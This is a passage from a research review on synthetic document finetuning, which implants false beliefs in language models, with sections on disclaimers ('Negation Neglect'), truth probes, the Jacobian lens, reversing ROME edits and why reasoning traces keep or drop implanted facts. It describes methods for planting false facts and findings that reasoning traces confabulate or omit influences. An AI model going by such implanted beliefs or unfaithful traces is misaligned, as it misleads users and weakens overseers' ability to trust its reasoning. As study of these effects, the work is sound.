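The obvious alternative to training on documents is to train on conversations, the format in which people will question the model. Slocum and colleagues generated synthetic conversations with much the same pipeline they used for documents. In one example, a user writing a curriculum for apprentice chefs asks for authoritative sources, and the assistant replies that professional bakers universally recognize 450°F as the right temperature.

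Developers normally train only on the assistant's replies and mask the user's messages. Slocum and colleagues found that this produced weaker belief than training on documents, while training on both sides of the conversation matched documents, possibly because the users' messages also contain the subject and its assumptions, so masking them removes part of the reinforcement. Chat format by itself evidently gives no advantage, even though the tests are also in chat format.

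OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models also had to be trained on conversations, because the available fine-tuning service did not accept plain documents. These models came to hold the implanted facts strongly, and the largest held them most strongly. This matters for anyone who can train a model only through a commercial service, and it suggests that the transfer problem depends mostly on what the training text covers.

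### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would still believe the content of its training documents if every document opened with a warning that it was fake. One version of the warning said that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another said that the document came from "Makebelievistan". A longer version also identified which parts of the universe context were untrue.

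The warnings lowered belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. The models could understand the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they pointed to the disclaimer and said no. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. After training, the models rated documents on the subject they were trained on as more realistic than the original model had. Warnings in synthetic conversations produced the same pattern, with a slightly larger effect in the user's message than in the assistant's reply.

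In 2026, researchers tested much heavier denials and named the effect Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document with several sentences stating that the story was false. Qwen3.5-397B agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% after training on the denied documents, compared with 92.4% after training on the same documents without denials. Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim barely reduced agreement. When the researchers put the denied documents in the prompt instead, the model agreed only 15.3% of the time, so it could understand the denials.

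Two changes to the documents did help. Including the true version of events, such as the name of the sprinter who won, reduced belief to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced it to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. A likely reason is that the model no longer has to predict the false sentence word by word, as it does when the denial is in a neighboring sentence.

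The claim that stayed at 7% was about Brennan Holloway, an invented man whose training documents said he was not a dentist. In open conversation the trained model denied that he was one, but it still filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence with a gap. When the researchers removed the training signal on words related to dentistry, the figure fell to 1.6%. The model had associated Holloway with dentistry without believing he was a dentist, much as Zhang and colleagues' models had associated Andoria with Copperton.

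The researchers also tried to keep a model from believing the claim. They trained a smaller Qwen model on the denied documents together with 150 question-answer pairs whose answers rejected or ignored the claim, and the model learned both to predict the documents and to answer this way. When they removed the question-answer pairs and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly. A model can evidently represent such a claim as false and still predict the documents, but ordinary training tends to move it toward believing the claim.

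In an informal result from the same group, a model was trained on documents that described, without denials, a magnitude 9 earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023. The model often recalled the event in its reasoning trace and then dismissed it as fiction, attributing it to the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researcher later suspected that the training had been too weak, but the example suggests how a long trace could lead a model to reject a very implausible implanted fact that it can attribute to a work of fiction.

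### Training a model to pretend

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, only an instruction to pretend fully prevented implantation. They wrote conversations in which the system prompt gave the universe context, labeled it false, and told the model to act as if it were true. After training, they removed the prompt and asked their usual questions, and the model did not assert the facts in any class. A similar instruction at the top of plain documents prevented belief in egregious facts and lowered scores on Context Comparison, but some belief in the other facts remained.

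Slocum and colleagues think the model learned the material as part of a role and confined it to that role. A simpler possibility is that the model could produce the right replies by reading the system prompt, which contained the whole false account, and so had little need to store anything in its weights. Negation Neglect found something close to this in a small experiment that involved no pretending. It described the claim in the user's message, masked that message, and used an entire document as the assistant's reply, and the model did not adopt the belief at all.

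Prompt-conditioned SDF may rely on the same effect, because it places each training fact in a masked tag. An experiment that tested the instruction to pretend separately from the facts in the prompt would help show how much each contributes.

### Two facts and a written trace

A reasoning trace can help a model use an implanted fact when a practical question requires combining it with another fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on facts about fictional couples, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included worked examples of such questions about 450 other couples, so the models had practice combining facts.

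All four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, recalled the single facts and generally answered the combined question when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues tried training the earlier layers on the marriages and the later layers on the birthplaces, so that the facts were stored in a suitable order, but this did not help. Neither did training the activations to represent the missing spouse. They suggest that the model learned "Hay" as an answer when it learned who Russ married, and as a starting point when it learned about birthplaces. Writing out the steps turns the answer into text that the model can start from.

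Models did combine facts silently in some conditions:

- Both facts had appeared in the same training document, or both were in the prompt.
- One fact came from fine-tuning and the other from pretraining. For example, the model learned that a fictional woman's favorite programming language is Scala and already knew who created Scala.

In the second condition, accuracy without a reasoning trace was about 20%. The models recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. If they needed both, their expected accuracy was at most 0.99 × 0.65, or about 64%, so they combined the facts without writing out their reasoning in roughly a third of the cases where they could have.

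An implanted fact about ovens is usually in this mixed position, since working out a baking time requires both the false temperature and true knowledge about cakes. A model that answers such a question without reasoning first may miss the implanted fact because it fails to connect the two, so a reasoning trace could raise the belief rate. SDF documents reduce this problem by stating the fact and its consequences together, which is one of the conditions under which models could combine facts without written reasoning. The models also write out their steps in the Fermi estimates that Slocum and colleagues published, so those scores partly depend on written reasoning.

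Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this, since their model correctly answered 92.5% of two-step questions about newly learned facts after training on the indirect text. The five worked examples in each prompt may have led the model to write out the intermediate city, or facts learned from indirect text may be easier to combine.

The model had no earlier biographies of the fictional couples in memory, so writing out the steps could not bring up a competing answer. The counterfactual edits of Gao and colleagues did have competing answers in memory. In their example about Harry Kendall Thaw, the model needed the reasoning trace to reach the second fact, but in that trace it also labeled the first fact fictional.

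## What activations and weights show about the two facts

When Qwen3-32B recalled the implanted marriage of Harry Kendall Thaw and then called it fictional, it must still have stored something that contradicted the marriage. It is less clear what an SDF model stores when it answers 450°F under every challenge. Training may have removed 350°F, or it may have kept 350°F and added 450°F as a more likely answer. This matters because a model can only revert to a fact it still stores.

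Researchers have looked for evidence in activations and in weights. Activations show how a model represents a statement while it processes a particular text, while weights determine what it could produce in response to any text. A model could therefore represent 450°F as true in every test and still have weights that would produce 350°F after a small change.

### A linear truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to tell statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, usually at the last token of a statement, a linear probe computes

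*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and *b* sets the threshold. If *w*·*h* + *b* equals 2, the probe gives the statement an 88% chance of being true, and if it equals −2, a 12% chance. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on statements whose truth they know. Using the probe on other subjects assumes that the same direction separates truth from falsehood there, and researchers have to check that assumption.

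Slocum and colleagues fitted their standard probe at layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements built from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real entities into 14 categories. Each statement was a multiple-choice question about an entity, such as a Colombian airline, followed by the right category or a wrong one. After confirming that the probe worked on other sets of simple statements, they applied it to questions about the implanted facts, each answered once with the true option and once with the false one. They counted a question as showing the implanted belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Random classification would meet that condition 25% of the time.

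SDF models met the probe criterion at high rates for most classes of fact. The main exception was the egregious class. The probe now classified the original fact as false, so the training had changed how the models represented both answers.

A fact in the system prompt also produced high rates. A system prompt changes no weights, so the old fact is still in the model, and prompted models readily return to it when challenged. The probe can therefore read "false" for 350°F while the weights still store 350°F. It measures which answer the model treats as true in the current context, and it can't show whether the other answer is gone.

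The probe is more informative when combined with a challenge. When Slocum and colleagues warned the model that it had been finetuned on something false, the probe's agreement with the implanted fact fell more in prompted models than in SDF models, much as the models' stated answers did. The probe was less reliable on statements formatted as ordinary conversations. Its agreement with the implanted facts was only moderate there, and it was also high for the unmodified model, so the direction it had learned may not transfer well to that format.

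### A probe that searches for a difference

The standard probe was trained on facts that nobody had implanted, so it could have missed something that sets implanted falsehoods apart. To look for such a difference directly, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more facts that they did not implant. They used this smaller model to make the experiment feasible, but the 40 implanted facts still required 1.6 million synthetic documents, 40,000 for each fact. To save computation, they left the usual web pages out of the training data.

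They then trained linear probes on activations from layer 15, labeling every statement by its actual truth. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 facts and tested on statements about the remaining one. This leave-one-out training prevents a probe from succeeding by memorizing particular subjects. The researchers call the method adversarial because training can select any direction that identifies the implanted falsehoods, as long as it also identifies true statements.

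The probes classified most of the implanted false facts as false. They failed on all the after-cutoff facts and on three of the five before-cutoff facts, which Slocum and colleagues describe as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. The three before-cutoff facts are more interesting because the model had seen news reports that contradicted them.

The probes' failure to find a difference is only moderate evidence that none exists. The probes were linear, used activations from one layer, and had to learn a direction that holds across subjects from 59 facts. The model could still represent false facts differently in a way that only a more complicated classifier would detect.

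A successful search doesn't prove disbelief either. Slocum and colleagues caution that false facts might look different because of side effects of the training, such as an unusual distribution of words in the documents, so they included implanted true facts from the same pipeline. When they removed those facts from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff falsehoods. Its results for two of them still largely matched the implanted version, and all the after-cutoff facts still passed. SDF evidently leaves traces of synthetic text that a classifier can use without detecting falsehood. The researchers worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could use the same traces to work out which of its beliefs to suspect.

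To see what the adversarial probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They compared the probe's direction with each feature's direction and examined the 20 strongest matches. A positive score means the feature pushes the probe toward "true".

| What the feature responds to | Example | Score |
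|---|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | Toronto is the capital of Canada | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | Nuclear bombs do not exist | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | A baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | A character who sticks to what he knows | +0.31 |
| Classification tasks | Labeling a statement true or false | +0.33 |
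| What is statistically normal | Data that resembles the training examples | +0.34 |

The features for false claims are expected in a truth probe. The feature for hypothetical scenarios is more suggestive, because it may mean that the model represents some implanted facts the way it represents "what if" questions. That would be a plausible sign of a second fact that the model keeps apart from its ordinary knowledge, though similarity to one feature is weak evidence.

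The features for normality probably reflect a quirk of the documents. Words expressing surprise appear in them much more often than in ordinary web pages, because the model that wrote them kept describing the false fact as unexpected but true. Asking an SDF model whether it has any surprising beliefs often brings out the implanted one. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relies on this quirk. A model can hold a belief and also represent it as surprising, so it may fully accept some of the facts that the probe separated.

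The document tag and the web pages are meant to reduce a general bias toward the implanted subject. Slocum and colleagues measured this bias in Qwen3-1.7B without those precautions, as the average change in activations on 2,000 passages of unrelated web text. Adding more of that change to the trained model made it write text that resembled its training documents. Detecting this bias with a probe does not show where either answer is stored.

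### Counting words for falsehood

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief without training a classifier on true and false statements. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. Each layer of a language model adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and the model scores every possible next token from the final version of that list. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this scoring step to an earlier layer as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens first corrects for what those layers would do. If *h*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*, the lens uses a matrix

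*J*ₗ ≈ ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ

which approximates how a small change at layer *l* would change the final state. It then scores the tokens as *U* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ), where norm and *U* are the model's own final normalization and scoring matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations point toward, even if the model never writes them.

The researchers fitted the lens on the unmodified Qwen3-8B, using 24 general texts. For each token and layer, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many matched a list of words expressing falsehood or confusion. The list had 15 English words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen's activations decode into both languages. The falsity score is the average of these counts, so a score of 0.5 means an average of one such word for every two sets of ten tokens.

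The table gives scores averaged over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model finishes reading a fact in the tag of its system prompt.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
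| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not used in training | 0.013 |

The two rows for ordinary SDF are the best evidence here, because the same model flagged other falsehoods but showed no sign of doubt about the one implanted in it. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar pattern when they averaged over the words of whole responses. When a model would have rejected the false fact, they ran that model on a response written by the prompt-conditioned model, so every comparison used text that treated the fact as true.

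The result for the prompt-conditioned model is less convincing. On a separate set of simple false statements, the original model scored 1.46 with the statement in the tag and 1.74 with it elsewhere in the system prompt. The trained models scored between 0.31 and 0.34 outside the tag and almost exactly zero inside it. Training had reduced the signs of doubt about anything in the system prompt and removed them in the tag. A score near zero could mean that the model believes the tagged facts or that it has learned to suppress doubt whenever it sees the tag. Refitting the lens on each trained model gave the same results, so the lens probably had not stopped working.

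The lens also poorly predicts which facts a model will give up. Sutradhar and Roger compared each fact's falsity score with how often the model still held the fact after a user had pushed back twice. In the prompt-conditioned model the correlation was +0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.26, so the scores did not help predict which facts the model would keep. After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to give up facts with higher falsity scores more often.

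Another limit is that the word lists include words for doubt but not the old answer. A model could store 350°F in its weights without activating any word for "false" when it reads about 450°F. Counting how often the old answer appears among the decoded words would test more directly whether the two facts are active at the same time, though it would still miss a fact that is stored but inactive.

### Neighboring beliefs

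If SDF replaced one fact cleanly, beliefs that follow from it would change too and everything else would stay the same. The study of SDF on two small models, which found that the new belief spread unevenly to related claims, tested this on Llama 3 with three egregious claims. It used mass-mean probes, in which *w* is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. For each claim, the probe estimated the probability the model gave to the claim, to 20 of its likely consequences, and to the negations of those consequences.

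| Claim and model | Claim itself | Consequences | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake recipe, 3 billion | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| False cake recipe, 8 billion | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Arithmetic varies by place, 3 billion | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Arithmetic varies by place, 8 billion | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the larger model, the probability of the cake claim rose to about 0.5, while the probabilities of its consequences hardly changed. The model seems to have added the new fact while keeping related beliefs that fit the old one. The arithmetic claim spread much further to related beliefs in the same model, so model size alone does not determine how much those beliefs change. The third claim, about a newly discovered dwarf planet, started at 0.85 or higher in both models and had little room to rise.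 These results also depend on how well the probe is calibrated, and they call for caution because it gave a probability of 0.68 to the idea that arithmetic varies by place in an unmodified model.

After the training, probes also separated obvious truths from obvious falsehoods less clearly. In the model with 8 billion weights, the average probe probability for true statements exceeded that for false ones by 0.88 before training, and by 0.67 to 0.78 after training on the three claims. The gap stayed at 0.88 after fine-tuning on neutral dialogue but fell to 0.75 after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Unfamiliar material can therefore have a similar effect even when it is not false.

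Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether named things were real or fictional, and the results suggest a broader change of this kind. They took the test from Nutter and colleagues (2026) and paired each fictional name with a real one of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. The table gives the average probability that a model called a name real, separately for fictional and real names.

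| Model | Real names | Famous fiction | Newly invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary SDF | 0.96 | 0.063 | 0.343 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.96 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The values for real names come from the comparison with invented names, and they barely changed. The loss is therefore one-sided. The SDF models still classify real things as real and mostly still classify Hogwarts as fictional, but they assign a probability of about one third to an invented mineral or river being real. The ordinary SDF figures are averages over the 25 single-fact models.

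A likely reason is that synthetic documents present many invented people, institutions and studies as real. A model that learns to predict them may also learn that an unfamiliar name is no reason for doubt. This would change how the model judges claims in general, making it harder to find where one fact is stored. If a probe or lens finds little doubt about 450°F, that may be partly because the model doubts all claims less. The lens scores are consistent with this. The ordinary SDF models flagged other false facts less strongly (0.324) than the original model did (0.534), although the two averages may not cover identical facts.

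### How small an update can be

Evidence from the weights starts with the size of the change. The rank of a LoRA correction *BA* limits how many independent directions it can change in a weight matrix *W*. With rank 1, the correction is a single column *b* multiplied by a single row *a*ᵀ, so the adapted matrix turns an input *x* into

(*W* + *ba*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + (*a*·*x*)*b*

A rank-1 adapter can only add a multiple of one vector, *b*, to the output. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has about 67 million entries, while a rank-64 adapter for it has about 1 million and a rank-1 adapter has 16,384.

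Slocum and colleagues trained rank-1 and rank-64 models on the same 40,000 documents. After one pass, the rank-1 models believed the implanted facts much less than the rank-64 models did. After ten passes, the rank-1 models believed them strongly. Implanting a belief evidently doesn't require a large change to the weights, though doing it with a small change takes far more training.

This makes wholesale replacement unlikely, because each adapted matrix still does nearly everything it did before. But the old fact could have been erased. If the model's memory of 350°F depends on one direction in one matrix, a rank-1 correction could cancel that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

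Rank also doesn't explain why facts implanted by SDF hold up better than facts implanted by direct edits. ROME's edit is rank 1 as well, and the fact it implants mostly disappears once the model reasons. The methods differ in that ROME calculates a change to one matrix from a single phrase, while an SDF adapter learns from thousands of documents that use the fact in different ways, and usually changes many layers.

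### Recovering the original answer from edited weights

Researchers have shown that a directly edited model can return to its old answer without further training. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to undo malicious edits using only the edited model, without knowing the original weights, the edited fact or the prompt. The task would be easier with the original weight matrix, because subtracting it from the edited one would reveal the change.

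Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered from largest to smallest:

*W′* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

A ROME edit is a rank-1 piece, and it has to be large enough to override the old answer. If the edit has size 30 and the largest piece of the original matrix has size 10, the largest piece of the edited matrix will be almost entirely the edit. Deleting that piece removes the edit and only a little of the original matrix. If the edit is closer in size to the original pieces, it mixes with several of them, and more pieces must be deleted to remove it.

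The researchers found that in GPT2-XL, an older model, the first piece had nearly the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3 8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit appeared to be spread over the first few pieces. The table shows the results of deleting the 15 largest pieces after each of 310 ROME edits.

| Model | Original answer returns (%) | Edited answer remains (%) | Distance from the original model, before → after |
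|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 93.9 | 1.0 | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J 6B | 78.7 | 2.3 | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 6.5 | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6 | 24.5 | 8.99 → 1.53 |

The distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the next token and equals zero when those probabilities are identical. Before any pieces were deleted, the edited models gave the original answer less than 1% of the time.

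Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of the model to name an edit's new answer from the edited weight matrix alone, and it succeeded in 88% to 99% of cases on the kinds of facts it was trained on. They attribute this mainly to overfitting, in which editing gives the new answer far too high a probability. A direct edit therefore looks like a conspicuous addition to the weights, and removing it restores the old answer.

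These recovery rates sometimes overstate how much old knowledge returned. The test compares only the next token, and the original model's continuation was often not a fact. For a prompt about where the music producer Bruce Fairbairn died, the original Qwen2.5 had continued "the age of 8", and the restored model did the same. Sometimes the repaired model gave a new answer. Llama 3 originally called the singer Doug Paisley Canadian, then Belgian after the edit and American after the repair. In all four models, removing an edit was easier than restoring the exact original answer, and the gap was widest in GPT-J.

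The method also can't show where the old answer was stored. Deleting the edit restores the original output, but this is equally consistent with the edited matrix still holding the old association and with other layers holding it while the edit overrode them. Either way, the old answer was still in the model after the edit, which helps explain why a reasoning trace can bring it back.

No comparable method exists for SDF. The researchers report that their method extends to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but it depends on an edit that stands out within a matrix, and a rank-64 adapter trained on varied documents may not produce one. Anyone who has kept a LoRA adapter separate can simply delete *BA*, which restores the original weights exactly and 350°F with them. But the model itself computes with *W* + *BA* at every step when it reasons about cakes, so the old answer can return only if some part of its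 reasoning produces an input to which the correction does not apply.

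## Why the old answer returns, and why it often does not

Directly edited models tend to lose the implanted fact when they reason, while SDF models mostly keep it. There are at least five possible explanations for this difference, and more than one may be right. They imply different effects of longer reasoning.

| Explanation | What happens in the trace | Effect of a longer trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores both facts | The wording of each step cues one answer or the other | Belief rate falls step by step |
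| Consequences clash | The model works out something that conflicts with its other knowledge | Belief falls for implausible facts and holds for plausible ones |
| The fact belongs to a role | Reasoning takes the model out of the role or kind of text in which it learned the fact | One drop when reasoning starts, then no change |
| Early commitment | The model makes a claim and then defends it | No change after the first claim |
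| Training never rewarded doubt | The model could question its premises but doesn't | No change, until developers train for it |

### Cues for two stored facts

A model that stores both temperatures could give either answer, depending on the text before it. If the model mentions professional bakers in its reasoning, it might answer 450°F, and if it mentions the instructions on a box of cake mix, it might answer 350°F.

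There is good evidence that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in three models, including Qwen3-32B, and sampled up to 100 answers to each factual question. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one sample was correct, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets. It did not clearly help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so the benefit came mainly from better recall.

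In further experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers found two sources of this benefit. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the trace with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. On the first set, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. The second is related facts. The researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned in its real traces and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Showing the model this list with reasoning off recovered most of the gain.

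*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly concludes that thinking mainly helps models find facts they already store. It also concludes that frontier models can reach 10–20% of facts only by thinking. The study considered two other explanations, that thinking makes a model's answers more varied or lets it infer the answer from other facts. Greater variety would not explain why models gave the correct answer in a larger share of samples for the same question with thinking on.

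These studies did not implant facts, so the answer that reasoning uncovered had no recently trained competitor. When a fact has been implanted, the related facts a model recalls could support either the old answer or the new one. After a direct edit, nearly everything the model recalls about cakes still fits 350°F, whereas SDF adds many details that fit 450°F. This could explain why the same kind of reasoning undoes direct edits but not SDF. It would also fit another finding from Gekhman and colleagues, that a trace containing invented facts is more likely to end in a wrong answer.

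One trace that Gao and colleagues published shows a model keeping one implanted fact and losing another. They trained the model on bare statements that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's and that Nathaniel Thorne is the US president, then asked who leads the country of the fast food chain that Sterling runs. In the trace, the model recalls Sterling's job correctly, briefly considers whether the president has changed recently, and answers Joe Biden. The question named Sterling, but nothing in it pointed to Thorne. A model trained on news stories about both men gave the implanted answer.

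### A falling curve and a flat one

A simple model shows what two stored facts would do to the belief rate. Suppose that at each step the old fact surfaces and wins with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and that the model never returns to the implanted fact afterwards. The implanted answer then survives *n* steps with probability

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an implanted belief has a probability *p* = 0.05 of reverting at each reasoning step, it survives 2 steps 90% of the time, 10 steps 60% and 30 steps 21%. Slocum and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to reason for these numbers of steps and found that the belief rate stayed flat. At most about 10% of traces switched between the implanted and original beliefs. If that held for 30-step traces, (1 − *p*)³⁰ would be at least 0.9, so *p* would be at most about 0.35%, a fourteenth of the assumed value.

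Early commitment produces a flat curve even if *p* is not so small. If the model can revert to the old fact only at the first step, and afterward keeps to whichever answer it gave, then *S*(*n*) = 1 − *p* for any trace of at least one step. The last column of the table assumes instead that the model never commits, but each sentence about 450°F brings up more detail supporting it, so the chance of reverting halves at every step.

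| Steps | Same chance at every step | Commits after the first step | Chance halves at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 95% | 90% |

An experiment on six facts could not distinguish the last two columns. The flat curve rules out a constant 5% chance of reverting at every step, but a model that stores both the original and the implanted fact could still produce it, as long as its reasoning keeps bringing up the implanted one.

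The falling curve might suit direct edits better. With *p* at 5% per step, about 20 steps would reduce AlphaEdit's 97.6% success rate to 35%, close to the 35.5% that Gao and colleagues measured. This match is weak evidence, because nobody has measured *p* and other combinations of *p* and step count would fit as well. Gao and colleagues compared trace lengths across their training methods and, for most of them, found no clear relation between length and performance. That weakens the idea that Llama 3.1 lost less than Qwen3-32B because it wrote less.

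The exception was ordinary fine-tuning on short answers, which made models much less likely to reason. In one example, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B opens its reasoning trace, closes it without writing anything, and gives the implanted answer. Its 99.3% success rate "with reasoning" is therefore poor evidence that the implanted facts can survive reasoning.

### Consequences that clash

A model that reasons for long enough about an implanted fact may reach a consequence that contradicts its other beliefs. For example, a model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F may work out that the outside would burn before the middle sets. If this is why models revert, they should revert mostly on implausible facts, and reasoning should do little to weaken belief in plausible ones.

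The results of Gao and colleagues fit this quite well. Reasoning raised the accuracy of their answer-trained Qwen3-32B from 71.9% to 99.0% on questions that combine several realistic new facts, but lowered it on counterfactual facts. In the trace where the model called Thaw's marriage to Bhardwaj fictional, it is unclear whether it had worked out that the marriage was impossible, because Thaw died before Bhardwaj was born, or had only found the pairing odd. If it had only found the pairing odd, it recognized a false statement without deducing anything from it.

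Noticing a contradiction often isn't enough to change the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, gave the model 100 questions, each with a passage supporting a false answer, and the model gave the false answer 78% of the time. According to one passage, the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. In its trace, the model notes that Oslo is near 60°N and the circle is at about 66.5°N, and names the region the circle actually crosses. It then answers Oslo, reasoning that the question is based on the passage.

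DeepSeek-R1 had an obvious reason to defer to the passage, since the user had supplied it. SDF models also tend to reconcile conflicting facts, even though they have no such reason to defer. The prompt-conditioned model of Sutradhar and Roger does the same, and in one example it dismisses the true account as outdated. These cases suggest that only a severe conflict leads to reversion, which would explain why switches toward the truth were concentrated in the egregious class.

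### A fact that belongs to a role

A model might learn a false fact as something to say in a certain role or kind of text, and stop asserting it when it starts to reason as itself. Slocum and colleagues showed that a model can be trained on a false account, with instructions to pretend, without asserting it afterwards. This explanation predicts that the belief rate drops once, when reasoning takes the model out of the role, and that further reasoning does not change it.

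The best evidence for it is Gao and colleagues' comparison of their background stories with bare statements of the same facts. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B, after training on multi-step questions, gave the new fact when asked directly and allowed to reason first.

| New fact presented as | Model trained on | Realistic facts (%) | Counterfactual facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-style story | Answers only | 98.2 | 72.3 |
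| News-style story | Reasoning traces | 100 | 97.9 |
| Bare statement | Answers only | 85.1 | 14.1 |
| Bare statement | Reasoning traces | 10.5 | 2.2 |

With bare statements, training on reasoning traces worked far worse than training on answers, even for the realistic facts. A clash with other knowledge is unlikely to explain this gap, because those facts were plausible. A more likely reason is that some of the traces contained skepticism and treated the fact as a user's instruction. The researchers gave no such instruction when they tested the model.

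The bare statements also hurt the models trained only on answers. On counterfactual facts, 98.0% of their direct answers were correct without reasoning and 14.1% with it. These models were not trained on the skeptical traces, so a role learned from those traces can't fully explain the drop. A fact with no supporting story may give the model little to recall in its favor.

For SDF the evidence is mostly against this explanation. The implanted facts carried over from documents to chat, and belief in them didn't fall when the researchers switched on Qwen 3's reasoning mode.

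### Commitment to the first claim

If a model settles on an answer early, the rest of its trace may only justify that answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a way to test for this by cutting a trace off after each sentence and having the model answer from what it had written so far. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half of the trace probably had no effect on it.

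*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used this kind of early stopping on three families of reasoning models and four tasks. The models typically committed to their final answer after a single pivotal step. They often kept hedging and checking their work afterward, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed. The researchers trained probes to recognize the point of commitment, and stopping there cut up to 55% of the trace with little loss of accuracy.

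Some decisions form even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe that could sometimes predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the traces often justified the new decision.

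In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark while adding the concept of antibiotics to its activations, and warned it about the true topic. In its trace, the model claims that the user first asked for a quark and then corrected it to antibiotics, and it writes a haiku about antibiotics. In other traces, the model claims that the injected topic was the original request, but it still ends with that topic. Similarly, if SDF makes 450°F a model's first thought about baking cakes, a longer trace may only give it more room to explain why 450°F is right.

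This comparison is limited because these studies changed activations while the model was running, whereas SDF changes the weights beforehand, and none of them tested a fact implanted by training.

Models do not always commit to an answer early. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the trace, probes predicted the decision barely better than a classifier that read only the text (0.64 to 0.68 against 0.631, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). At the end of the trace, the probes' score rose to 0.976. Boppana and colleagues found early commitment mostly on easy recall questions, which are similar to a question about oven temperature. The strength of the belief probably also matters, since *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong initial beliefs mostly gave the same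 answer with and without reasoning.

The cause of inconsistent answers is harder to identify. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that frontier models often write reasoning that supports a bias linked to the question's template. The researchers considered whether the models might just be recalling different facts on different occasions, which is close to the idea that a model stores both the old and the implanted fact, but they believe several lines of evidence favor after-the-fact justification.

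A trace can also leave out what influenced it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier work finding that when reasoning models demonstrably use a hint, they mention it only 25–39% of the time. If 350°F does not appear in a trace, that is therefore weak evidence that the old fact had no influence.

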